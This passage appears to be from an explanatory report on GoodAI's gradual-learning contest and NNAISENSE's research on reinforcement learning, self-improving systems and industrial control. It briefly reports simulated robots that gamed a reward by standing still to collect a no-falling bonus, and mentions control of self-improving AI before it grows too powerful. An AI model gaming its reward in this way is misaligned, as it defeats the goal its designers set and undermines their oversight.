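This measure would have been useful for ordering tasks, but it captures only part of what makes them hard to learn. If the right reply in the four-symbol task could be any of the 256 byte values, the task would have 2,560 states, and the upper limit would rise only from 5.3 to 11.3 bits. But an agent that tried one value at a time might make 255 mistakes before its first reward, up from three. The measure is also the same for every learner, whereas the difficulty of a mini-task depends greatly on whether the learner can already read.

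The paper contained diagrams of a few micro-tasks and left the calculations for future work, so GoodAI had to use its own judgement to decide the order of the curriculum.

### What happened in the evaluation

Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered. GoodAI received 13 submissions, only eight of which included an agent.

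GoodAI's staff tested the agents on a secret curriculum, which they had made by changing and extending the public one. They ran the tests with and without a "scrambler" that changed the symbols, and found that the scrambler made the curriculum significantly harder. A programmer who knew that the word "true" would appear could write that knowledge into an agent, but with the scrambler on, the agent would have to discover the word's role for itself.

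No agent finished all the tasks. The best one came close to completing 25% of them, and some used all 24 hours of their allotted computing time on the first task. GoodAI therefore awarded none of the $30,000 for working agents.

For the ideas prize, some of GoodAI's staff first read the 13 papers without looking at the agents' performance. The four papers they rated highest all came from contestants whose agents had also done better than the rest, which suggests that the ratings were picking up something real. The final jury included Tomas Mikolov, one of the Facebook researchers behind CommAI-Env, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. They found the best entries closely comparable, but thought all of them needed more work to show that they were on the way to robust gradual learning. The jury named no winner and split the $7,000 second prize among four finalists:

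- Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut with a robotics company
- Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer who discovered the contest two months before the deadline and spent almost 150 hours on it
- Andreas Ipp, a physicist in Vienna, who received the most points and also won a graphics card
- Susumu Katayama, a computer scientist at the University of Miyazaki in Japan

### Why did the agents fail?

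GoodAI blamed some of its own choices, including the 256-value interface, which it said caused "too many (unnecessary) technical difficulties". It planned to allow only printable characters in future. A rough calculation shows why this could matter. By default, once the environment had given an agent enough information to answer perfectly, the agent had 50 questions to produce its ten correct answers. If that period started with the first question, an agent trying byte values in random order would have to find the right one by question 41, and would have a 41/256, or 16%, chance of doing so. With the 95 printable characters, the chance would be 43%.

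But an agent that noticed the environment only ever sent four symbols could try those first and would hardly be affected. Learning to ignore irrelevant possibilities was one of the skills GoodAI wanted to see, so the interface was partly an unfair obstacle and partly a legitimate test.

GoodAI also thought that some of the early tasks had moved on to new instances too quickly. *MagicHaskeller-based Incrementally Learning Agent* (Katayama, 2018) discusses this in more detail. Katayama's agent searched short programs for one that matched its experience, and it could add useful programs to its library as building blocks for longer ones, which was a fairly direct form of gradual learning. He expected it to manage the string tasks up to about micro-task 12, but it got stuck at 7.2.

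The simple solution to that task was to remove the first word of the input. The agent instead looked up an answer in its memory of earlier exchanges and removed the first word of that answer. This worked only after the memory had filled up, and the environment started a new instance before then.

With longer instances, Katayama's agent might have passed, but only by collecting many examples first, when a much quicker method was available. GoodAI said that learning from limited data was not the point of the round, but it also defined gradual learning by how few steps an agent needed on a new task. It is hard to see how the contest could have separated gradual learning from learning with limited data. Katayama blamed his own program as well as the environment. He thought it should have penalised memory look-ups more heavily, a change he had no time to make, and that he had built in too many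 specialised "instincts".

The tasks may have been too hard or badly designed. Frank Buss, a programmer who commented on Rosa's launch post, tried a ten-symbol version of the simplest task by hand and could not solve it until he read the code. He predicted that nobody would write a program that solved everything. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that when the company tested its curriculum on people, some did not get through the first tasks, but at least one person solved each task. He added that the advanced tasks were easier for people because of what they already knew.

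These tests are weak evidence that the contest was winnable. Poliak gave no numbers and did not report that any one person completed the whole series. The people tested also worked without the scrambler, which GoodAI considered adding to human tests only after the round ended. Nobody seems to have shown that a person or a program could pass the curriculum the agents faced.

When Buss asked for a series of micro-tasks that could teach an agent to solve two of the hardest example tasks, Poliak admitted that GoodAI did not have one. He agreed that developing the right curriculum was "half of the problem". The contestants were therefore trying to build agents to learn from a curriculum that might not have worked.

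Still, the agents would probably have failed even with a better interface and longer instances. Baroni and colleagues had conjectured before the contest that the machine learning of the time could not solve even the mini-tasks without "astronomical amounts of training examples". The eight agents are weak evidence about the best methods available in 2017, since the finalists were mostly individuals working in their spare time. But GoodAI, which had its own research team and a direct interest in the problem, did not present an agent that could pass either.

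Nobody finished, probably because the agents' methods were weak. The result was so uninformative mainly because of the round's design. An agent that spends 24 hours on the first task has no earlier skill to reuse, so its failure is not evidence about gradual learning. GoodAI considered stopping such agents early in future rounds and adding a public leaderboard to keep contestants motivated. It also wanted to drop the ideas prize from programming rounds because the jury had struggled to judge technical proposals from limited information.

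Researchers now have better tests of learning from interaction. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. Its designers first tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the first months, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the second setup, at its highest reasoning setting. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Small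 teams have done well too. Tufa Labs won the open contest with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The interface still makes a large difference. Two settings tripled an earlier model's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

### How much of the $5 million did GoodAI pay?

Rosa said at the launch that GoodAI would probably repeat the round if nobody passed. After the results he promised to continue it in 2018, and GoodAI kept the unsolved tasks secret so it could reuse them. The repeat apparently never took place. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge*, a later summary of the programme, describes only two rounds, with 698 registrations and 72 submissions in total. The second round ran from January to May 2018 and asked for written proposals on avoiding a dangerous race to build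 AI.

GoodAI's *Round results* gives the prizes for both:

| Round | Prizes awarded | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual learning, 2017 | One $7,000 prize, split four ways | $7,000 |
| The AI race, 2018 | Three of $3,000 and three of $2,000 | $15,000 |
| Both rounds | | $22,000 |

This is 0.44% of the $5 million. The lack of a winner in 2017 explains only a small part of the gap. Even if GoodAI had paid the first round's prizes in full, the total would have been $65,000, or 1.3%. Most of the money stayed unspent because the contest stopped after two small rounds.

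GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* records its support for the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest organised by Imperial College London, the University of Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. More than 60 entries attempted tasks based on studies of animal cognition. GoodAI gave no figure for any money it contributed, so the $22,000 total for its own two rounds might not include everything it spent on prizes.

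## How did NNAISENSE's researchers expect to reach general AI?

NNAISENSE's founders shared GoodAI's belief that an agent should learn faster as it collects skills. But GoodAI wanted people to write the agent's curriculum, while Schmidhuber had proposed in 2011, before NNAISENSE existed, that the agent should invent its own tasks.

The papers closest to a plan for general AI came from IDSIA, the research institute where the founders had worked. NNAISENSE's own papers on learning agents dealt with narrower problems, such as how to train an agent with simpler methods and how it should explore.

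### PowerPlay: a machine that sets its own tasks

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, took his inspiration from babies, who play without any outside reward and later reuse what they have learned. A PowerPlay system starts with a simple problem solver, s_0. It then searches for a pair made up of a new task, T_i, and a modified solver, s_i, and accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

1. The old solver, s_(i−1), cannot solve T_i.
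2. The new solver, s_i, can solve it.
3. The new solver can still solve all the earlier tasks, T_1 to T_(i−1).

For example, if the solver can already add small numbers, "Add 2 and 3" is not a valid new task, but "Double 4" might be. The solver could learn it through a small change that adds a number to itself. If the change broke addition, the system would reject it and keep searching. The search favours pairs of task and change that are short to describe and quick to check, so it tends to find easy tasks just beyond the solver's current ability. Doing an old task faster or with less memory also counts as a new task.

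Schmidhuber explained in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) that he left the choice of tasks to the machine because human teachers generally do not know which tasks a network cannot yet solve but could easily learn. GoodAI faced the same difficulty in its General AI Challenge, where the staff had to guess the right order of tasks.

However, the three conditions don't require the tasks to be useful to anyone. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the tasks the machine set itself might not help it with some tasks set by people, and might even slow it down. He also expected new tasks to become harder to find over time. Earlier skills make related ones easier to learn, but preserving them rules out more and more changes to the solver. He called for experiments to find out when the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

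Rupesh Srivastava, who later worked at NNAISENSE, and the company's co-founder Bas Steunebrink programmed the system for *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2012). The networks kept generating new problems to solve and often reused parts of earlier solutions. Schmidhuber called these experiments illustrative, and they did not show whether the skills would help with problems that people wanted solved.

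### One Big Net: new skills without forgetting

In *One Big Net For Everything*, Schmidhuber (2018) proposed a way for a single recurrent network to keep learning without catastrophic forgetting, which happens because training on a new skill changes the weights that old skills depend on. The design merged the two networks that Schmidhuber (2015) had given an agent, one to choose actions and another to predict what would happen.

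The network would learn each new task as follows:

1. The system makes a copy of the trained network and a copy of the original, untrained one. It trains both on the new task by trial and error, for instance with evolutionary methods, and gives each the same amount of time. The untrained copy is there in case earlier learning has made the other one too biased.
2. If either copy succeeds, the system records its inputs and outputs while it performs the task.
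3. The system retrains the main network to reproduce these recordings along with those of all its older skills that are still useful. It also trains the network to predict what comes next in every recording, including failed attempts.
4. If neither copy succeeds within the time limit, the system moves on to another task and returns later. Once it can solve none of the remaining tasks, it doubles the limit.

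Trial and error is slow and, in Schmidhuber's view, practical only for fairly small networks. But once a copy has found a good behaviour, the desired outputs are known, so the main network can learn them through ordinary supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. For example, one copy might learn always to go to the north-east corner of a maze and another to the north-west corner, both ignoring spoken commands. During retraining, the main network could learn which command goes with which behaviour without any more trips through the maze.

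Schmidhuber expected the retraining to make later learning faster too. A network with limited room has to store what its skills have in common, which it can then reuse. He supported this with an argument from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the network already has a program p and needs a program q, K(q | p) is the length of the shortest program that computes q when p is available. If q would take 40 bits to write from scratch but only 15 bits given p, a search through all bit strings of the right length has 2^15 candidates instead of 2^40, or about 34 million times fewer.

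The saving is real if the tasks are related and the search can use p. But the argument does not show that retraining a network will store p in a reusable form, which is the difficult part. The first step, finding a new behaviour by trial and error, also remains as slow as before. Schmidhuber reported no experiments in the paper and gave only IDSIA as his affiliation.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

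NNAISENSE's researchers then tried reinforcement learning without the usual reward predictions. Standard methods typically learn to predict how much reward an action will bring and use those predictions to choose better actions. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, a joint report from the company and IDSIA, Schmidhuber (2019) made the reward an input instead. The agent receives a command such as "get this much reward in this many steps" and learns which action to take.

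Supervised learning can be used for this by relabeling past experience. A reward indicates how well an action worked but not which action would have been best, so it doesn't provide the correct answers that supervised learning needs. But whatever an agent did was a correct way to get the result it got, so every stretch of its experience can serve as an example of following a command to produce that result. A single run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches.

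A world with three states, Start, Middle and End, is enough to show how this works. From Start, the agent can jump to End for a reward of 1, or walk to Middle for a reward of −1. From Middle, it can reach End by going left for a reward of 4 or right for a reward of 2. After trying every route, it has these examples of how to finish an episode:

| State | Desired total reward | Steps left | Action |
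|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | Jump |
| Start | 1 | 2 | Walk |
| Start | 3 | 2 | Walk |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | Right |
| Middle | 4 | 1 | Left |

Suppose a user asks an agent at Start for a reward of 3 in two steps. The agent looks up the command, walks, and receives a reward of −1. It subtracts this from the reward it still needs, 3 − (−1) = 4, and reduces the time limit to one step. The updated command matches the last row, so the agent goes left and finishes with a total reward of 3.

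In general, several actions may fit the same command. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, defined a behaviour function that gives each action a probability:

B(a, s, r, h) = N_a(s, r, h) / N(s, r, h).

Here N is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s, last h steps and earn a total reward of r, and N_a is the number of those that begin with action a. Without a time limit, the command "get 1" at Start would match one jump and one walk, so each would have a probability of 1/2.

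A table cannot handle commands that have never come up, so Srivastava and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate B. The agent began with random actions. It kept its most rewarding episodes, trained on them, and then received commands to score a little more than it had so far. If its best episodes averaged 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, the next commands would be for between 100 and 120. The new attempts supplied more examples, and the cycle repeated.

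They compared the method with five standard ones in four simulated environments, with 20 runs for each final comparison:

| Environment | Compared with | Result of the upside-down method |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | DQN, A2C | Solved; similar to DQN, behind A2C |
| Avoiding attacks in the game *Doom* | DQN, A2C | Clearly better than both |
| Moving a swimming robot | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Better than TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
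| Balancing a double pendulum | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Much slower; some runs failed |

The method did especially well when the researchers withheld all reward until the end of an episode. Most of the standard methods became unstable or very slow, or failed completely. In the spacecraft task, only one of them, a version of A2C, did well, and only with very few settings. The upside-down agent kept much of its performance, and on the pendulum it improved. This makes sense because its training examples connect each action to the total reward for the rest of the episode, so it does not matter much when the reward arrives.

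Srivastava and colleagues also asked a trained spacecraft agent for different scores. Its scores closely followed the requests, with a correlation of about 0.98, although some other agents could not produce very low scores on command. Ordinary networks had given very inconsistent results, so the researchers used designs in which the command multiplied other signals inside the network, so that the agent's behavior would depend on it.

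The method has a more basic weakness when chance plays a large part. Suppose a gamble pays 10 points one time in ten and loses 10 points otherwise. An agent that trains on its successes learns that gambling gets 10 points, so when a user asks for 10, it gambles and loses 8 points on average. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged that relabelled examples show only what *can* fulfil a command, not what is best. They saw little sign of harm in their tests, where chance was limited and agents could often recover from bad luck.

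Aviral Kumar and colleagues published a very similar method soon afterwards, with a different motivation, so NNAISENSE shares the credit for the approach's later success. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the approach has worked best with transformers, the type of network used in large language models, when they learn from recorded data.

Follow-up work closer to the company was modest. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained agents to follow commands that specified how the reward should compare with a given number. They used a simple choice problem and CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) extends the approach to other kinds of model, such as random forests, which combine many decision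 trees.

### Model-Based Active Exploration

An upside-down agent explores by aiming for slightly more reward than before, which helps little if it has never received any. A year earlier, *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) had studied how an agent could explore without any reward from its environment. All three researchers worked at NNAISENSE.

Shyam and colleagues wanted the agent to plan a route to places where it expected to learn something. Many curious agents instead find something new by accident and then receive a bonus for going back to it. Their agent trains several models of its surroundings, each on a different subset of its experience. Given a state and an action, every model predicts the probabilities of the possible next states. The models agree where they have had enough training data, but tend to make different predictions elsewhere.

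The agent measures this disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

u(s, a) = H((1/N) Σ P_i) − (1/N) Σ H(P_i),

where P_i is the prediction of model i, N is the number of models and H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In words, it is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the predictions. With two models and two possible outcomes, left and right, the values in bits are:

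| Predictions | Uncertainty of the average | Average uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain of left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 50% left, 50% right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One certain of left, one certain of right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows why the measure is better than looking for surprises. If an action is like a coin toss, its result will always be unpredictable, but the agent has nothing more to learn from it. An agent that rewards itself for prediction errors may keep tossing the coin. In the third row, one of the models must be wrong, and trying the action once will help show which.

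At each stage, the agent uses its models as a simulator to find actions that should lead to a lot of disagreement. It carries them out in the real environment, adds the results to its data and retrains the models. For continuous quantities, such as the position of a robot's leg, the researchers replaced Shannon entropy with a related measure, Rényi entropy, which they could calculate exactly.

Their first test was a row of 50 states in which the agent could move left or right. In about half of the states, chosen at random, the two actions had the opposite effect, so always choosing "right" did not work. The new method explored every possible move in around 15 episodes, while two established methods had explored 40% of them after 60. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it only explored, while the other two also tried to collect reward. When Shyam and colleagues made one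 end of the row behave randomly, the agent took longer but still explored everything.

They also sent a simulated four-legged robot into a U-shaped maze. It reached the far end in 40 episodes, while agents that explored in the more usual way got only about halfway in that time. But the models it learned were not good enough to plan useful tasks in the maze, even when the researchers made the models larger and trained them longer.

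The most relevant test for general AI used Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent first explored with no task in mind, and the researchers then used its models to teach it to run and to flip over. Random exploration was enough for running, but flipping required directed exploration, and the new method did better than the usual ones. The same knowledge therefore served two tasks that the agent had not known about while exploring. This is a small example of generality, although both tasks used the same body and surroundings.

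The method uses less data than competing methods but needs more computation. Its measure also doesn't account for how one observation can make the next less informative. In the row of states, the agent sometimes planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states when it could have visited many different ones.

Researchers have continued to use disagreement between models to guide exploration. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), which other researchers developed at the same time, uses the variance among models' predictions as a reward. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) credits Shyam and colleagues and builds their continuous measure into a controller that explores and performs a task at the same time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025)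 derives the same link between disagreement in an ensemble and expected information gain. The method has proved useful for exploration and control without being part of a general AI.

### Steunebrink's self-improving systems

Steunebrink worked on a different kind of machine. Schmidhuber had earlier designed the Gödel machine, an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves that the change is beneficial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had worked on ways to implement it, but *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), which they wrote with Thórisson, argued that proofs were a poor foundation for such a system in the real world.

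They had three objections to relying on proofs. A proof holds only under its assumptions, and nobody can describe a complicated environment completely. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far a formal system can prove its own reasoning sound, so a machine that relies on proofs has trouble establishing that its successors are reliable. Finally, searching for provably beneficial changes is likely to take far too long.

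Their alternative, experience-based AI, makes many small changes and finds out which ones work, without having to prove anything about them in advance. Its knowledge consists of "granules", small pieces that can predict the result of an action or work backwards from a goal to an action. For example, a robot might have a granule for opening doors by pushing them. If a door stays shut when pushed and the robot sees a person pull it open, it adds a granule for pulling and keeps the old one. The system adjusts its confidence in each granule according to how well it works, and deletes those that fail.

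People supply the system's main goals and constraints, and can revise them while it runs. Before the system commits to a subgoal, it simulates the consequences and checks them for conflicts. The system cannot modify the fixed controller that connects knowledge to goals.

This design is more practical than one that waits for a proof, but the first objection still applies. A record of past success also depends on the future resembling the past, and the simulations are only as good as the granules. Steunebrink (2017) proposed education as the answer in a January 2017 talk, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. Teachers would repeatedly test the system's understanding under pressure as it grew, and they would have to finish before it became too powerful to control directly.

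Such an education needs a way to compare tasks, which the researchers did not have. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger, Steunebrink and colleagues compared AI with aeronautics, where engineers can calculate how a change in wind speed will affect an aircraft. They sketched a way to describe tasks in terms of time, energy and other physical quantities, but wrote that a full theory did not exist yet. GoodAI had a similar problem when it tried to measure the difficulty of its curriculum.

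One experience-based system, AERA, learned to hold spoken interviews by watching people, according to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), an earlier report with the same title as the talk. A European research project paid for that work before NNAISENSE was founded. The company's connection with the later work is also weak. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, identifies Steunebrink as a co-founder of NNAISENSE but lists IDSIA as the institution for his $196,650 grant. The 2017 talk listed both organizations.

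The work continued elsewhere. In *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, Thórisson developed a theory of machines that start with a small program and learn cause and effect. In *The Holon System* (2022), Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, who gave their affiliation as General Systems Theory, defined general intelligence as "work on command", the ability to respond at once to a change in the task or surroundings. They argued that an ordinary trained neural network could not do this because its weights are fixed once it is in use. Language models have since undermined that argument by solving the games in ARC-AGI-3 without retraining for each one.

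Steunebrink's emphasis on experience has held up better. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that a system cannot improve without limit by training only on its own output. It needs continued outside input, such as new data or contact with an environment, or some ingredient that current systems lack.

### How much progress was this towards general AI?

Comparing an experienced agent with a new one, as GoodAI proposed for its contest, could test the central claim that each skill makes the next one easier to learn. Neither of NNAISENSE's two reinforcement learning papers reports such a test.

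Srivastava and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment and tuned the settings each time. Their command inputs suit a general agent, since a user could in principle ask for any goal, but the experiments varied only the amount of reward and the time. Shyam and colleagues came closer to a general agent with the running robot, whose models they used for two tasks. They did not test whether learning the first task made the second easier to learn.

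The methods might have been combined in one agent that explored by looking for disagreement, learned to follow commands from what it found, and stored its skills in one big network. The published experiments tested only the exploration and the commands, separately and in simulation. When Schmidhuber said in 2018 that a small team could build an AGI because many of the puzzle pieces were known, he had designs for several of them but had not shown that they would work together.

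## How did NNAISENSE's research become industrial control?

NNAISENSE already had industrial customers while it still described itself as working towards general AI. Its researchers had learned to train controllers by trial and error in simulation. This method suited factories, which have many machines that need controlling and that produce the data needed to build a simulator. Between about 2018 and 2020, the company went from presenting this work as a step towards general AI to presenting it as its purpose.

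### Training a controller in a model

Engineers can't let an untrained program experiment on a furnace or a car. They can do most of the training in software instead:

1. They record the machine's state s(t), such as its temperatures, the action a(t), and the state that followed. They train a neural network M to predict the next state, s(t+1) ≈ M(s(t), a(t)). If a good physics simulator already exists, they can use that instead.
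2. They train a second network, the controller, to choose actions in the model. It may make millions of mistakes there without damaging anything.
3. They connect the trained controller to the real machine.

The third step is risky because the controller has learned to suit the model, and feedback can make up for a moderately inaccurate model but not for a very bad one. Suppose a furnace is 20 °C too cold, and the model has learned that each extra unit of fuel adds 5 °C. The controller adds 4 units. If a unit really adds only 4 °C, the furnace ends up 4 °C short, and the controller detects the shortfall and adds a little more. But if a unit adds 11 °C, the furnace overshoots by 24 °C. The controller then cuts 4.8 units, which leaves the furnace 28.8 °C too cold, and the swings keep growing.

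### Parking, running and turning a cube

The December 2016 parking demonstration with Audi worked this way, using a simulator. Audi said the model car was one-eighth of full size and the test area was three metres square, with a metal frame for a parking space. The car had to find the frame before parking in it. In its announcement, carried by the Swiss start-up news site Startupticker, NNAISENSE called this the first use of reinforcement learning to park a vehicle and said the car could start from any position, but gave no success rate.

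The accounts also differ on the car's sensors. NNAISENSE said the system learned from raw camera data only, while New Atlas listed two cameras and ten ultrasonic sensors. Both could be right if the network used the images and other software used the ultrasonic readings. The difference matters because measuring distance directly would make parking much easier.

NNAISENSE's next success was still in simulation. In Learning to Run, a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), teams had to make a simulated human body run through an obstacle course. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018) explain the task in *Learning to Run challenge*. Every 10 milliseconds, the controller received 41 numbers about the body and the next obstacle, and chose how strongly to excite each of 18 leg muscles. It had ten seconds, or 1,000 decisions, to get as far as possible over soft balls fixed to the ground,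 and one of the muscles that swing the leg forward was sometimes weakened. The score was the distance in metres minus a penalty for straining the ligaments, which the organisers had set lower than they intended.

The contest drew 442 teams. NNAISENSE trained its entry with reinforcement learning and described it in "Reinforcement Learning to Run... Fast". The organisers read reports from nine leading teams. Six had built on DDPG, a standard method that can reuse old experience, and the others on PPO, which learns from fresh attempts. Simulating muscles was slow, so methods that needed fewer attempts had an advantage.

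The highest score in the contest was 45.97, while the organisers' own baseline scored about 20. Kidziński and colleagues do not say which team got the highest score, but they report that the top five entries all scored above 40. If it was NNAISENSE, it beat second place by less than six metres. The organisers ran each finalist ten times on a course the teams had not seen, and the top three scored fairly consistently, so the win was probably not luck.

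The contest was a good test of control, but only in simulation. The runners also moved differently from people. Their knees were too bent when the foot landed, and their hips swung too far. The score rewarded distance, so it gave little incentive to develop a natural gait.

A 2019 project with Festo, a German automation company, used all three steps. Festo's soft robotic hand, the BionicSoftHand, had to turn a twelve-sided object until a chosen side faced up. Festo's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that engineers used depth-camera data to build a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the hand. The controller then learned the movements in this copy by trial and error. NNAISENSE and Festo showed the hand at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, according to the title of a video listed by startup.ch. A soft hand is harder to model than a small car because its fingers bend and the object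 can slip. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that the approach could work on difficult machines, although a trade fair doesn't test reliability.

### Evolving a controller

NNAISENSE also trained controllers with evolutionary search. Backpropagation depends on calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the result, but many simulators return only a score. An evolutionary method can use the score alone, by trying many slightly different sets of weights and moving towards those that score better.

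Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020), in *ClipUp*, improved one step of this process. They started from an existing algorithm called PGPE, which keeps a current set of weights, x, and a spread, σ, that determines how far it looks around x. In each round, PGPE draws random changes δ and tests both x + δ and x − δ. It then estimates the best direction, g, by averaging

((score of x + δ − score of x − δ) / 2) × δ

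over all the pairs. If adding δ helped, the pair pulls x towards δ, and if it hurt, the pair pushes x away.

ClipUp determines how far to move in that direction. It keeps a velocity, v, which carries over part of the previous moves:

v′ = m·v + α·g/‖g‖.

Here ‖g‖ is the length of g, so dividing by it keeps only the direction. The step size α sets the length of the new push, and m determines how much of the old velocity remains. If v′ is longer than the maximum speed v_max, ClipUp shortens it to v_max without changing its direction. ClipUp then adds the resulting velocity to x. By default, m is 0.9, α is half of v_max, and the total spread ‖σ‖ is 15 times v_max.

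For example, take a controller with two weights, currently x = (5, 5), and a maximum speed of 0.2. The step size is then 0.1 and the total spread is 3. PGPE draws two changes, (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and runs four variants in the simulator:

| Change | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +(2, 1) | (7, 6) | 12 |
| −(2, 1) | (3, 4) | 8 |
| +(−1, 2) | (4, 7) | 11 |
| −(−1, 2) | (6, 3) | 9 |

The half-differences in score are 2 and 1, so the direction is

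g = ½ × [2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (−1, 2)] = (1.5, 2).

Its length is 2.5. Dividing by 2.5 and multiplying by the step size gives a push of (0.06, 0.08). If the previous velocity was (0.2, 0), ClipUp keeps 90% of it, or (0.18, 0), and adds the push to get (0.24, 0.08). This new velocity has a length of about 0.25, which is over the limit, so ClipUp shortens it to about (0.19, 0.06). The new weights are (5.19, 5.06), and the next round searches around them.

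PGPE also widens the spread if distant variants score better than average and narrows it if they score worse. In this example both pairs average 10, which is also the overall average, so the spread stays the same.

If an engineer multiplied all the scores by 1,000, g would become 1,000 times longer but the push would still be (0.06, 0.08). This is useful because the size of the rewards may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether a factory measures waste in kilograms or tonnes. Toklu and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft landing with four reward scales. ClipUp's average score stayed between 263 and 270. The scores of Adam, the optimiser most researchers used for this job, varied much more. With one of its step sizes, Adam scored 264 when the researchers ranked the variants, but only 112 when they used the original rewards divided by 1,000.

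On two standard walking robots, ClipUp and Adam performed about equally well in the end, although ClipUp learned faster on the more complicated one. The researchers had to remove a bonus for not falling over because the robots learned to stand still and collect it. ClipUp's limit on update speed also helped when the researchers used larger update steps. All 30 training runs reached the official standard for walking with the limit, while 8 of 30 failed without it.

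ClipUp also solved a much harder version of the walking task, with a network of 3,985 weights and at least 10,000 variants per round. It took 750 million simulated steps and about 15 hours on a 64-processor cloud machine. Nobody could run that many steps on a physical robot, so evolutionary search depends heavily on a good simulator.

The method also depends on running many simulations at once. In August 2022, NNAISENSE released EvoTorch, a free library for doing this. *EvoTorch* (Toklu, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) explains that graphics chips suit this work because each variant can be scored independently. The library can run both the scoring and the evolutionary algorithm on these chips. For simulators that work only on ordinary processors, it can divide the variants among many computers. In one mode, workers create and score their own variants and send back only their estimates of the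 best direction, which greatly reduces the data they need to send.

In a test with 100 variables and many misleading local solutions, larger populations found better answers in fewer rounds. EvoTorch includes PGPE, the algorithm used with ClipUp, and CoSyNE, which Gomez and colleagues published in 2008. The news item on its release, listed by Startupticker, called EvoTorch the world's most advanced evolutionary algorithm library, which is hard to verify. Toklu and colleagues cite three other recent libraries that also use graphics chips, and their main argument for EvoTorch is that it works with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework.

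### What NNAISENSE did for factories

There is much less evidence for NNAISENSE's industrial work than for its research. Controls, Drives & Automation's *NNAISENSE demonstrates power of AI via new website* (2020) describes three projects, mostly as the company presents them. One of them, a wind turbine project, also appears in Mulligan's *Advanced AI Engine for Automated Blade Damage Detection* (2019). Metrology News' *TRUMPF Partners with NNAISENSE Cutting* gives a customer's view in an interview with Dieter Kraft of the machine tool maker TRUMPF.

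| Industry | Partner | Use of AI | Evidence for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Not named | Not specified | The company lists steel among its partners' industries |
| Glass | SCHOTT | Help operators keep melting tanks in the best condition | Company claim of new insights; no figures |
| Additive manufacturing (3D printing) | EOS | Model how a laser fuses metal powder | Company claim of higher throughput and quality and less waste; no figures |
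| Wind power | Sulzer Schmid | Find damage in drone images of turbine blades | Aims and expectations only |
| Sheet metal | TRUMPF | Sort finished parts into boxes | Customer's plans only |

SCHOTT melts glass at more than 1,600 °C in large tanks full of sensors. The glass project made sense because a neural network could find patterns in the readings that operators would miss. But the operators still controlled the tanks, so the project was closer to the first step, modelling a machine, than to the automatic control that NNAISENSE had demonstrated with Audi. The EOS project also produced a model, and it is unclear from the description whether a trained controller ever ran the printer.

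The first version of the wind turbine inspection system would flag every suspicious area on a damaged blade so that experts could concentrate on those. This conventional use of image recognition would be valuable if it worked, but it has little to do with the company's research on agents that learn to act.

TRUMPF had a more ambitious problem. Its machines could cut sheet metal automatically, but people still had to sort the parts, which varied in shape and thickness. Kraft said that TRUMPF had found only two companies that might be able to automate the sorting, and that only NNAISENSE had the necessary industrial experience. He also said that TRUMPF had talked to people who had already used NNAISENSE's approach, which is some evidence that customers were satisfied. However, Kraft was still hoping to add TRUMPF's own "Proof of Concept". TRUMPF and SCHOTT had also both invested in NNAISENSE,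 so neither is an independent source.

### How the company's stated purpose changed

In its January 2017 investment announcement, NNAISENSE called itself an AGI and "very deep learning" start-up. The DataCareer profile, from around 2017 or 2018, still listed general-purpose AI as the company's ultimate goal. It described the work with industry as a way to test NNAISENSE's technology and to move from perception to automation and then to general AI.

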